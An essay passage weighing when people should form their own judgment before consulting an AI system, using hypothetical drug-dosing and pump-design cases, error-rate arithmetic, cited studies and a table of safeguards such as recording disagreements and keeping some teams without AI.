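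The doctors' results support the same conclusion. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores for final diagnoses and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI alone scored 87 percent, slightly above both groups of doctors, though the difference was not significant. Jo's equations show that fast learning does no long-run harm when the code is already right. Where experts have established the right answer and a mistake can injure someone, as when the recommended dose of a drug changes, everyone in an organization should adopt that answer quickly.

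This argument is stronger against acting on dissent than against recording it. An engineer who suspects the seal can write that on a form and still replace the sensor, as the assistant recommends. If the pump comes back, the company has learned something at very little risk. The argument also has less force where nobody knows the right answer yet, because the assistant's 95 percent figure comes from other questions.

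### Choosing for drug dosing and for product design

Two hypothetical examples are a hospital where nurses use an AI system to calculate doses of high-risk drugs and a medical-device company where a team is designing a new pump.

For dosing, suppose the system is right 99.5 percent of the time and a nurse's own calculation 97 percent, again with independent errors. In 1,000 doses, the two will disagree about 35 times, and the system will be wrong in about five of them. The nurse will be wrong in about six of every seven disagreements, but her calculations will still reveal nearly all of the system's errors. If she saw its answer first and deferred, those five errors could reach patients. At a minute per dose, the check takes about 17 hours for every 1,000 doses, which a hospital might accept for a few dangerous drugs but not for paracetamol. The hospital should probably skip the check in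 an emergency, given how badly people did in Zhi and colleagues' short session when they had to start alone.

A disagreement should stop the dose until a pharmacist settles it, but it shouldn't entitle the nurse to use her own figure. The hospital should also thank nurses for every query, right or wrong. Rewarding only the correct ones would discourage the thirty that turn out to be wrong, and nobody can tell in advance which those are.

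The design team faces nearly the opposite conditions. Nobody knows which pump design is best, a bad idea does little harm until someone builds it, and the company benefits from the team's best design rather than its average one.

| Safeguard | Drug dosing | Product design |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment first | Yes, for high-risk drugs outside emergencies | Yes, a few minutes of private ideas before the AI joins the search |
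| Some people without AI | No | A few teams, chosen by lot and changed with each project |
| Hiring and moving people for difference | Only among those who review the dosing rules | Yes, including engineers from service depots |
| AI devil's advocate | No, a pharmacist settles disagreements | Worth trying before the team commits to a design |
| Varied AI answers | No | Yes, with different starting ideas for each team |
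| Recorded disagreement | Yes, with the pharmacist's decision and the outcome | Yes, including the designs the team rejected |
| Credit | For raising a query | For ideas that survive testing |

Having teams write down ideas before they use the AI would combine two findings that nobody seems to have tested together. Huang and colleagues' early-access teams did best, but they wrote down few ideas of their own. Five minutes alone first would preserve the team's own ideas and still leave time to compare them with the assistant's suggestions.

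People should then choose among the proposals. When Huang and colleagues had ten language models rate them, the models' ratings showed a benefit from AI but no difference between early and late access. Human experts rated the two 0.59 standard deviations apart. A company that relied on the models' ratings might conclude that it doesn't matter when people get access to the assistant.

Keeping some teams without the assistant is the most expensive measure in the design column and has the least direct evidence behind it. The company could decide beforehand how many projects to give these teams. If, after those projects, none of their ideas has been used in a pump and no other team has borrowed from them, the company should give them the assistant too.
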